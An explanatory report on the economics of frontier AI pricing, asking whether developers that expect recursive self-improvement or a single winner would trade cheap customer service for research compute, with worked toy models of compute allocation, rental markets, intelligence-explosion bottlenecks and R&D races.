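# Would AI developers that expect recursive self-improvement or a single winner still compete on price?

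## The claim and the terms it uses

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. This report calls the companies developers and their models frontier models. Developers also use their models for AI research, and some people expect this to lead to systems that improve themselves faster than any rival can follow. That expectation seems to support a claim about prices: a developer that believes such a system is within reach will put little effort into cheap and efficient service. It would charge high prices, ration its best model or keep it off the market, and use the chips for research.

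Prices alone are not enough to determine whether developers behave this way. Imagine two developers that both charge $50 for the same amount of text from comparable models. The first doesn't have enough chips to meet demand at a lower price, so it charges enough to reduce demand to what it can serve. The second could serve more customers but wants the chips for research. A difference might appear if each company got a new data centre. The first would take on more customers, probably at a lower price, while the second could use all the new capacity for research without serving more customers.

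OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $10 per million units of text read and $50 per million written. The trade news site Forkast noted that Anthropic had set the same prices days earlier for Claude Fable 5.1. On the expectation explanation, developers set prices like these because they expect self-improvement or a single winner. On the ordinary-pricing explanation, costs, capacity, demand and competition are enough to explain them.

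### What a customer pays for

Developers bill by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. Input tokens are what the customer sends: a question, a contract, a folder of code. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost more, largely because the model has to produce them one after another, whereas it can read input in parallel. Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier request. The developer has kept the intermediate results, so reading the text again (a "cache read") takes little work. OpenAI gives its customers a formula for the bill, which comes to this:

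token charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

The table compares OpenAI's listed prices for its three GPT-6 models with those on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
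| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |

OpenAI's three tiers are an example of versioning, in which a company sells several grades of a product and customers sort themselves by how much they will pay. Prices also vary within a single tier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the input and cache rates double when a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens.

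The cached rate gets little attention in headlines but can greatly affect the bill. A long working session might use 10 million cached tokens, half a million fresh input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At Astra's standard rates, that costs $10 + $5 + $5 = $20, excluding the fee for writing to the cache. At Fable 5.2's rates, it costs $2 + $4 + $4 = $10, which is half as much, although Fable 5.2's headline prices are only a fifth lower.

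That comparison is based on both models using the same number of tokens, which they would not do in practice. Suppose a customer wants a bug fixed and can choose between two hypothetical models. Model A charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Model B charges $2 and $10. Model A reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000, which costs $2.00 per attempt, and it succeeds 90% of the time. Model B reads 800,000 tokens and writes 100,000, which costs $2.60 per attempt, and it succeeds 65% of the time. If the customer retries until the bug is fixed, the average cost of a fix is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. That is $2.22 with Model A and $4.00 with Model B, so Model A is cheaper per fixed bug even though its tokens are five times the price.

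The token counts in this example are plausible. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, resends everything it has read so far at each step. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, cites a study of eight frontier models in which coding tasks done this way took roughly a thousand times as many tokens as an equivalent chat request. Most of the cost came from the resent input. The same task could also take up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, so "the cost of a task" is an average over a wide range.

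Price-performance is how much capability a customer gets per dollar, and the cost of a completed task is the best measure of it. A developer can improve price-performance without changing its token prices, by training a model that needs fewer tokens or fails less often. An unchanged token price is therefore weak evidence that a developer neglects its customers.

### One stock of chips, several uses

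Inference is running a trained model, no matter who requests the output. Serving is inference for users outside the company, whether or not they pay. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, training runs, producing training data and running the developer's own AI research agents.

Much of this work can run on the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. According to reported figures, OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training and about half for serving customers. In 2024, research and training had taken the larger share. The share used for serving customers therefore grew, though this is limited evidence because it covers one company over two years.

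Chips used for training and chips used for serving customers are not perfect substitutes. A large training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, while serving can be spread over many sites, and some chips are much better suited to inference than to training. But an AI research agent also uses inference, so it can run on the hardware that would otherwise serve customers. This could make the opportunity cost of serving, which is the value of the best other use of the same computing power, very high.

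### Self-improvement and a single winner

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. "Intelligence explosion" is a common name for a very fast version of this loop. In a winner-take-all outcome, the leader gains nearly all the profit or power and later entrants cannot catch up.

Some definitions of winning go much further. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a December 2024 post by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is about whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A footnote gives two definitions of a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Davidson tends to define it as control of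 more than 99% of economic output, with the ability to keep it indefinitely. A smaller prize, such as a lasting hold on most of the industry's profit, would be enough to change a developer's prices.

Neither recursive self-improvement nor a single winner implies the other, though people often conflate them. Suppose a developer's model helps build a better model, which helps build a still better one. A rival could then train its own system on the latest model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and nearly match it without paying for the steps in between. If the rival published its system's parameters, anyone with the hardware could run or sell this open-weight model, and the leader's advantage would shrink further. The leader can try to prevent this by limiting access, so it has a reason to hold models back. According to *AGI and World Government*, a note from the research organisation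 Forethought, competitors may soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first, or a large enough intelligence explosion may turn the first project into a de facto world government.

A market can also end up with one winner without self-improvement. If training a competitive model cost $10 billion, and the incumbent could respond to any newcomer by cutting prices or releasing an improvement it had held back, few investors would fund a newcomer.

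The two beliefs can push prices in opposite directions. A developer that expects self-improvement has a reason to move chips from customers to research. A developer that expects the market to go to whoever signs up the most customers has a reason to use penetration pricing, which means charging little now, even at a loss, to gain customers who will pay later.

### The claim as a chain of premises

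Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows:

1. The developer expects a very large prize from self-improvement, from a winner-take-all outcome or from both.
2. More research compute now raises its chance of getting the prize.
3. Serving customers uses up compute that research could have used.
4. So the developer serves less, or charges more, than it would if it did not expect the prize.

The first premise is about belief. If the developer is wrong about self-improvement, its prices still reflect the mistake. The third is the one most exposed to ordinary commercial facts. It fails if the developer can rent more chips at the going rate whenever it wants them, because research and serving then no longer compete. It also weakens if serving pays for the chips that research uses, since fewer customers now could mean less research compute next year. (A formal model makes the conditions exact, and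 it belongs to the economics of scarce computing power.)

The conclusion compares the developer's price with the price it would have charged without the expectation, which nobody can observe, rather than with last year's price. Costs in this industry fall quickly, so a developer could cut its prices every few months and still charge more than it otherwise would have. The claim is therefore harder to confirm or refute than it looks.

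Stronger versions of the claim need more evidence. In the weakest version, the developer does not try to offer the lowest price it could. This is true of almost any company with some market power, so it reveals little about what the developer expects from AI. Price cuts like those of 2026 are consistent with this version, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have stopped caring about price.

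A stronger version of the claim is that the developer rations its best model while selling weaker models freely. Rationing can mean delaying release, limiting use, choosing customers or setting a price that few will pay. It is easier to observe than a missing discount, but it also has other causes. OpenAI requires approval for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, where the obvious worry is misuse. Anthropic has restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, for reasons that need to be examined separately.

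The strongest version of the claim is that the developer stops selling altogether. That would be easy to see, and one company that expects recursive self-improvement and still sells frontier models is enough to show that the belief does not always make a developer stop selling.

### Where the argument came from

In their post on merging AGI projects, Davidson and Hadshar were mainly worried about concentration of power, but they also touched on prices. Competition, they wrote, "incentivises selling better products sooner to more people for less money". They argued that a single project would lack this pressure and would not need to sell its most advanced systems to keep up. One objection in the forum discussion that followed was that a monopolist would still want to sell, at monopoly prices. The reply was that, with a big enough lead, it could sell weaker models at a large markup and keep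 the most advanced ones to entrench its position.

The same discussion included a toy case in which several equal projects all decline to sell. Setting up a service costs each of them $10 million. A lone seller would make $100 million, but several sellers would push the price down to the cost of inference, and each would lose its $10 million. All of them might then prefer that nobody sell. The discussion also included three objections to the case: a rough version of the service may be cheap to launch, the first seller keeps an advantage with customers who do not compare carefully, and real markets rarely leave a profitable service unoffered. The case does not depend on self-improvement, so a developer's refusal to sell would not by itself show what it believed.

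A more technical argument appeared in January 2025, soon after OpenAI released o1, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, whom the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted on 16 January, wrote that much of the point of such a model was "to generate training data for the next model". When o1 eventually reaches a correct answer, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the successor on the reasoning that remains. An expensive model may then be worth more to its developer as a source of training data than as a product.

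This argument supports rationing, but not neglecting cheap service. A developer that keeps its large model for internal use can distil it into a small one and sell that for very little. Its customers would never use the best model, but they could still get more for their money each year.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how the leading developer would divide its compute in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is automated during 2027. The developer uses 33% of its compute to serve outside customers in 2024, 28% in 2026 and 13% by the last quarter of 2027. By then, running the AI researchers takes 6% and their experiments take 35%, because research labour is so plentiful that compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. Total compute grows so fast that the amount used to serve customers still increases more than 20-fold,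 from the equivalent of 75,000 H100 chips to 2 million.

*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest statement of the chain. It argues that companies with AI systems that can do research will use them mainly for research and will care less about selling their most advanced models to millions of people, though they may still sell weaker or narrower ones for revenue. It also lists obstacles: developers may need customers' interactions for training, a successful public product helps with hiring, and investors want to see users and revenue. The author considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely but plausible. A commenter doubted the economics, arguing that cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, which lowers the value of being slightly ahead.

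By July 2026 a version of the idea had reached the business press, with a motive unrelated to self-improvement. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an article in the technology newsletter Big Technology, suggested that developers might keep their best models to themselves and use them to build software products that competitors could not match. The article conceded that this would probably wreck the income developers earn from metered access, a serious matter for companies about to list on the stock market. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had rejected the idea that week, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

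Davidson and Hadshar disagree with Big Technology about how rivals affect a developer's willingness to sell its models. Davidson and Hadshar say that competition gets the best systems onto the market. Big Technology says that a developer with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, while one with rivals close behind may do better to keep its best model to itself and sell products instead.

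## Economic theory: when computing power is scarce

### Marginal cost and opportunity cost

Whether a belief in self-improvement raises a developer's prices depends on what the developer gives up when it serves a customer. The technology analyst Ben Thompson separates two kinds of cost in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an article in his newsletter Stratechery. The first, marginal cost, is the cost of making one more unit, and it sets a minimum price. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on a factory and then $10 on each widget. It will keep making widgets at any price above $10, even if it never earns back the $1,000, because each sale brings in more than the widget costs to make.

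For AI the floor is very low. Once a developer has its chips, answering one more request costs it mainly electricity, which Thompson notes is a fraction of the cost of the chips. Nobody leaves the chips idle to save power, so the owner has to decide what to run on them, and the cost that matters is the opportunity cost.

The best alternative use of a chip may be serving other customers rather than doing research. Most of Thompson's examples involve a choice between groups of customers. ChatGPT's consumer users take up computing power that OpenAI could sell to businesses running agents, and Microsoft has held chips back from cloud customers for its own products and researchers. A developer can therefore face a high opportunity cost, and charge a high price because of it, even if it has no view about self-improvement.

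### A developer with eight units of compute

A small model shows where belief comes in. The numbers are illustrative: they make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any company.

A developer owns 8 units of compute and cannot get more. Each unit can serve one unit of demand. To sell x units, the developer has to set its price at 10 − x, and it uses the remaining compute for research, where it values each unit at v. Leaving electricity aside, it chooses x to maximise

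(10 − x)x + v(8 − x)

The first part is revenue from customers and the rest is the value of the research. Selling a little more brings in the price of the extra sales but also lowers the price of everything else the developer sells, so the extra revenue per unit is 10 − 2x. The developer should keep selling until that falls to v:

x = (10 − v)/2, and price = (10 + v)/2

| Value of research compute (v) | Units sold | Price | Revenue | Units left for research |
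|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | no sales | 0 | 8 |

When v rises from 2 to 6, the price rises by a third and sales halve. When v reaches 10, a unit of research is worth the most that any customer would pay, so the developer stops selling.

The developer's belief affects the price only through v, which is the size of the prize multiplied by how much one more unit of compute raises the chance of winning it. If the prize is worth 10,000 and a unit of compute raises the chance of winning by 1 in 5,000, v is 2. If it raises the chance by 1 in 1,000, v is 10. So a developer can be sure that the prize is enormous and still sell as usual if it thinks a few more chips would hardly change its chances.

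Holding v fixed makes the no-sales result look easier to reach than it is. v should fall as research gets more chips, because the hundredth experiment is usually worth less than the first. The developer would then stop selling only if the eighth unit of research compute were still worth 10.

In the model, two kinds of scarcity can lead to the same price and sales, which makes them hard to tell apart. A developer with only 3 units and no interest in research sells all 3 at a price of 7. A developer with 8 units and a v of 4 also sells 3 units at 7. If each gets one more unit, the developer without research sells 4 units and lowers its price to 6, while the other uses the new unit for research and keeps its price at 7.

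Rivals change the result. Suppose three developers sell interchangeable services, have plenty of chips and each decide how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given (Cournot competition). If all three value research compute at 2, the price is 4. If all three value it at 6, the price is 7. If only one values it at 6, that developer can't earn enough from customers to justify serving them, so it leaves the market and the other two charge about 4.67. A lone believer therefore has little effect on the price customers pay. Real services are not interchangeable, so a believer with a clearly better model could stay in the market at a high price, but cheaper models would still limit what it could charge.

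### When a developer can rent chips

So far the developer has had only its 8 units of compute. Now suppose it can rent more, or rent out its own, at 3 per unit. Using a unit for customers then costs it 3, because it either gives up 3 in rent or pays 3 for a replacement. It sells until 10 − 2x equals 3, which means 3.5 units at a price of 6.5, regardless of how much research is worth to it.

When compute rents for 3 per unit, a sceptic that values research compute at 2 rents out everything it doesn't need for customers. A believer that initially values research compute at 6 rents extra capacity until another unit is worth only 3 to it. Both charge customers 6.5. Without the rental market, the believer would have charged 8 and the sceptic 6. Renting lowers the believer's price and slightly raises the sceptic's, because the sceptic can now earn 3 from chips it valued at 2.

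In the real market, some developers mainly use compute rented from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI also estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the market is competitive, the price of renting should be close to the cost of owning. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) points out that the market isn't competitive, because Nvidia has such a large share of chip sales, but cites work by Epoch AI that found the two costs to be fairly similar.

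The condition that is harder to meet is that a developer can rent as much compute as it wants without affecting the rate. Epoch AI found in a May 2026 newsletter, summarised on its *AI scaling* page, that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Thompson expected Anthropic, which was short of compute, to get more from cloud companies by "paying dearly for the privilege". Developers can therefore still get scarce compute if they pay more for it. If a large developer's own demand for research compute pushes its rental rate from 3 to 4, its price to customers rises from 6.5 to 7, so the belief behind that demand has some effect on what customers pay.

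A widely shared belief has a bigger effect. Suppose every developer wants more research compute and the rental rate doubles to 6. Each then sells 2 units at 8, just like the believer that could not rent. But a developer that thinks self-improvement is nonsense also charges 8 because it pays the same rent, so its price reflects what other companies expect. Ordinary demand could raise the rental rate just as much if millions of customers started running agents, so we can't tell from a high rent alone what is causing it.

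Thompson suggests that a developer may also be able to get cheaper chips by stopping rivals from distilling its models. Other companies can buy computing power to run open-weight models, which strengthens the frontier developers' competition and raises the price of the chips they need. If rivals can't distill a frontier developer's models, computing power becomes less valuable to everyone else, so the developer may be able to get it on better terms. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to control access to its best model, even if it expects no self-improvement.

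### When sales pay for research

Chips also cost money, much of which comes from customers. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and includes the remark that "Paying for it requires revenue from end customers".

Suppose a developer cares only about research. It owns 8 units of computing power, can rent more for 3 each, and has no money except what its customers pay. How much should it sell?

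- If it sells nothing, it has its own 8 units for research.
- If it sells 2 units at 8, it has 6 of its own left and earns 16, enough to rent 5.3 more. That makes 11.3.
- If it sells 3.5 units at 6.5, it has 4.5 left and earns 22.75, enough to rent 7.6 more. That makes 12.1.

The developer gets the most research compute by charging 6.5, the same price an ordinary profit-seeking developer would choose. Charging more would slow its research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for a similar link in its models of AI progress, in which higher economic output finances more computing power, which can relieve a shortage in research.

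The weak point in this argument is timing, because customers' money may arrive too late to buy the chips that a developer wants today. Suppose that the developer cannot rent or borrow this year, and that its revenue can only buy next year's compute, at 3 per unit. If compute next year is just as useful as compute now, it still charges 6.5. If compute next year is only half as useful, it needs two units later for each unit it gives up now, so it sells only 2 units and charges 8. At 30% as useful or less, it stops selling, because even its first sale, at a price of 10, buys only 3.3 units next year. The size of the prize doesn't affect these choices, since it applies equally to both years. Urgency does, because a developer that expects the race to be over by next year has little use for next year's chips.

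A lender who shared the developer's optimism could solve even this problem by paying for chips now, if any were available to rent. So a developer's own belief can raise its price if it cannot get more chips at the going rate or cannot raise the money in time. Otherwise, belief affects customers through the chip rental rate, which developers pay whether they are believers or sceptics. Sales may also help research in ways besides raising money, such as by providing data and feedback, which would be another reason to keep prices down.

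### How much a commercial developer would spend on training

A developer that spends half its compute on making new models is not necessarily neglecting its customers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, written when OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, gives a reason to expect roughly that split from any company that wants to serve its users cheaply.

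A developer can usually improve a model's answers by spending more on training or on running the model (inference). It can train a small model on much more data than usual, which costs more at the start but makes every later answer cheaper. Or it can spend less on training and have the model write out its reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumes that ten times as much training compute lets a developer cut inference compute to a tenth with no loss of quality for users.

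Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (a thousand billion billion operations) for training and 100 for inference. It could instead use 10 for each, which would give users answers of the same quality and reduce the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

The trade-off doesn't have to be one for one. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α, the cheapest mix has these shares:

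training = α/(α + β), inference = β/(α + β)

A small shift towards training increases training compute in proportion to β times its current level, and reduces inference compute in proportion to α times its current level. When the increase and the reduction are equal, the developer can't save anything by shifting further. With α = 2 and β = 1, this happens when two-thirds of the compute goes to training. Epoch AI checks this with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. From an equal split, a small shift towards training lowers the total to about 283. From a split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same shift raises the total to about 315.

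The argument also implies that research and cheap service can go together. If the developer in the earlier example, which uses 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference, gets four times as many customers, it would need 40 units for inference with the same model, or 50 in total. If it instead used 20 units for training, inference would also take 20, for a total of 40. Doubling the training compute would halve the compute needed for each answer. An outsider who saw only the increase in training might conclude that the developer was giving its customers lower priority.

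Epoch AI's result assumes that the trade-off holds around the developer's actual choices and that the developer can foresee demand. The calculation also ignores the falling price of compute, which favours spending on inference later, and the possibility that memory limits affect inference more than training. Epoch AI thinks that if the prediction fails, the most likely reason is that a developer has already used every known technique to save on inference and still has a much larger inference bill.

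The prediction also allows a wide range of splits between research and inference. One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if α were above 10 or below 0.1 when β is 1, and the evidence on these techniques doesn't support values that extreme. Anthropic's spending is well within this range. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The research figures probably include a lot of experimentation, which Epoch AI's argument doesn't cover. Still, a research share of half or two-thirds is poor evidence that a developer expects self-improvement, since a company with purely commercial aims might choose the same share.

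### Research budgets fixed in advance

In the model, a developer can move a chip from research to customers whenever it likes. Real companies may be less flexible. An interview in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, included the claim that groups within leading AI companies continually compete for compute. The interviewee wondered whether the companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that companies don't shift compute between research and serving customers so easily. According to the reader, each research team gets a compute budget in advance and always queues enough experiments to use almost all of it.

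This is one reader's comment, with no figures from any company, but it is plausible, and it changes what we can infer from short-term prices. Suppose the developer with a v of 2 has set aside 4 units for research and 4 for customers, and demand suddenly grows so that it can sell x units at a price of 14 − x each. If it could move its chips freely, it would sell 6 units at 8. With a fixed research budget, it sells 4 units at 10. The price has risen from 6 to 10 within weeks, even though nobody at the company has changed their mind about self-improvement.

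The objection is much weaker over a year. Whoever sets the research budget also decides how much compute is left for customers. Likewise, in Whitfill and Wu's model, a company first decides how much compute to use for training and inference and how much research it wants done, and then finds the cheapest combination of researchers and research compute for that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the division of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down, so it evidently regards the division as something it can change.

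A developer's belief in recursive self-improvement or a single winner should therefore show up in its annual budgets and its plans for new data centres. A price rise during a busy month, or a temporary limit on use, is weak evidence of whether the developer holds that belief.

### Whether compute limits self-improvement

The same ChinaTalk reader also argued that if experiments already use all the research compute, adding AI researchers may not speed up research much, because the new researchers would need better ideas than the existing researchers to get their experiments run. This is part of a wider dispute about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves with a fixed stock of chips. The answer affects v, but it is not obvious whether it raises or lowers v.

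Tom Davidson set out the sceptics' case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips. A million AIs doing research could design better experiments, but past a certain point they would be waiting for results. Since good ideas also get harder to find, progress would then slow down.

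Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits the pace of progress. When thinking and compute start with equal weight in the standard formula, unlimited thinking can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Sceptics at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of roughly 6 times today's pace. A value of 0.83 raises the ceiling to 32 times, and at 1 there is no ceiling.

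Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while self-improvement would change the ratio of thinking to compute many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. His most interesting argument is that researchers need experiments rather than chips, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count. Davidson responds that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

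He put the chance of an explosion despite these limits at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers the case where AI has already taken over the research. Its simulations suggest that, even with constant compute, progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before.

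Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They looked at how the mix of compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute got cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means thinking could easily replace compute. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, σ was about zero, which means more thinking without more experiments would achieve nothing.

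Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but Davidson says this number has changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, it considers an explosion impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it says that nobody yet knows whether they do.

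Whether σ is low or high, it has opposing effects on v, and therefore on prices. If σ is low, each additional chip for experiments matters a lot, which raises v, but self-improvement soon runs out of compute, which makes the prize smaller and lowers v. If σ is high, the prize may be enormous, but AI researchers can make do with fewer experiments, so a developer has less need to take chips from its customers. The belief that makes self-improvement look most promising is therefore not the one that makes chips for experiments most valuable. A developer could also value compute very highly without expecting an intelligence explosion, if it expects the market to go to whoever is slightly ahead.

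Running the AI researchers also takes chips that could serve customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this use of compute but leaves out experiments and training. In the model, self-improvement sustains itself only if AI takes over more kinds of research task and each chip supports more AI research as the technology improves. The second requirement, efficiency, is harder to meet. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient; below 2, progress would fade. In simulations that varied the uncertain figures, 49% of cases led to an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and a shortage of compute for experiments could still stop the process.

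Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that AI progress already sustains itself. They calculate that it would if a one-point rise in a model's score on a capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point is 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, though it has been increasing.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported evidence from inside Anthropic that the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) calculates what this implies for researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, progress varies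 with the square root of labour, so research labour has to become four to nine times as productive. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates that it has to become about ten times as productive.

Under her formula, if labour becomes nine times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, an extra research chip contributes three times as much progress as before. In the 8-unit model, that would raise v from 2 to 6 and the price customers pay from 6 to 8. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises METR on the basis of the same incentive. A developer whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to increase its research compute in proportion, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration rather than METR's 80%. The additional compute need not have come from customers,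 because a growing company can give most of its new chips to research and still serve more people than before.

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to serve people. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in AI capability came from algorithms that achieve more with the same compute or less, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). In the 8-unit model with v at 6, an improvement that halves the compute needed to serve a customer lowers the price from 8 to 6.5. But if the same improvement lets each chip run twice as many AI researchers, and the developer values each researcher as much as before, v doubles to 12 and the price returns to 8. Prices in this model fall only if serving efficiency grows faster than the value of research chips.

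## Economic theory: when sales help a developer win

In the model with 8 units of compute, customers bring the developer only money. A developer that expects the market to end up with a single winner may want customers for other reasons too. It can learn from their requests where its model fails, and it may be able to train the next model on what they did. Growing use impresses investors and helps with hiring. A company that runs its coding agents on one developer's model also gives less work, data and money to that developer's rivals.

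Let b be the value of all this for each unit sold, on top of the price. The developer now chooses x to maximise

(10 − x)x + bx + v(8 − x)

which gives

x = (10 − v + b)/2, and price = (10 + v − b)/2

The value of research compute, v, raises the price, and an equal b lowers it by the same amount. A developer that expects both self-improvement and a single winner could have a high v and a high b, and its price depends only on the difference between them.

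### Two developers with the same price

A believer values both research and customers highly, whereas a sceptic values customers only for the money they pay and has modest uses for research.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Value of research compute (v) | 6 | 2 |
| Extra benefit per unit sold (b) | 4 | 0 |
| Units sold | 4 | 4 |
| Price | 6 | 6 |
| Units left for research | 4 | 4 |
| Most it would pay for one more unit of compute | 6 | 2 |

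Complete records of prices, sales and even how each developer splits its chips wouldn't distinguish the believer from the sceptic, but what each would pay for more compute would. Each would use a ninth unit for research, where it is worth 6 to the believer and 2 to the sceptic. If a cloud company offered that unit at 5, only the believer would buy it. A high bid doesn't prove that a developer is a believer, though, because a sceptic with too few chips to serve its customers would also bid high.

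If both developers can rent chips at 3 per unit, v does not affect the price, as before, but b still does. The believer sells 5.5 units at 4.5, while the sceptic sells 3.5 units at 6.5. In this case, expecting a single winner leads a developer to compete harder for customers.

Revenue needs separate treatment because the model already counts it once. A developer that can't borrow may value a dollar of revenue at more than a dollar because it can spend the revenue on chips. Suppose v is 6, b is 0 and each dollar of revenue is worth two dollars to the developer. It then sells 3.5 units at 6.5, instead of 2 units at 8. But however badly it needs money, it won't charge less than 5, the price at which revenue peaks, unless it gets something from customers besides their payments.

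The size of b depends partly on whether developers get chips by winning customers or win customers by having chips. Ben Thompson of Stratechery reports that OpenAI told investors its early build-up of computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Thompson was less sure. He expects the most compelling products to win the most users, and developers to spend the resulting revenue on compute, sometimes from a competitor. His example is Anthropic's deal for a share of Google's own AI chips, which he treats as taking supply from Google. He also allows that supply may matter most if more compute is what makes a product better, which would favour v over b.

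### Races for a prize

The number of rivals affects how much a developer values research. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms racing for a prize of known value. Each firm pays for its research once, at the start. A firm that pays more can expect to make the discovery sooner, and the first to make it takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each firm spends less because its spending is less likely to win the prize. The discovery is still expected sooner, because more firms are looking for it.

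In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) instead have firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then pay for research continuously until one of them wins. This reverses the result for spending, so each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals. More rivals lower its chance of winning, but they also shorten the time it expects to keep paying, so raising its rate of spending adds less to its expected total cost than it would with fewer rivals.

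A made-up example shows both effects. The prize is worth 72, there is no interest or fixed cost, and a firm's yearly rate of discovery is the square root of its spending divided by 12.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms pay once, at the start** | | |
| Spending per firm | 9 | 8 |
| Expected wait for a winner | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| **Firms pay until someone wins** | | |
| Spending per firm per year | 4 | 5.8 |
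| Expected wait for a winner | 3 years | 1.7 years |

AI developers pay in both ways. Chips bought or committed to years ahead are like Loury's single payment, while salaries, electricity and short-term rentals are closer to Lee and Wilde's version. So these models don't settle whether a new rival would make a developer divert more chips from serving customers. The models also leave out customers, so we can learn something about v from them but nothing about b. *Technology Ladders and R&D in Dynamic Cournot Markets* models firms that compete for sales while investing in research that may suddenly lower their costs. In that model, market leaders tend to invest more in research, so having more customers and doing more research can go together.

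Both older models assume that a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, not on what it has already learned. This fits AI poorly because developers build on their earlier models. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys models in which experience also matters. If enough research is certain to produce the discovery, a firm that falls far behind may as well give up, and the leader doesn't have to speed up to stay ahead. If discovery is uncertain, a follower can catch up, and in some simulations it spends more than a leader that is relying on what it already knows.

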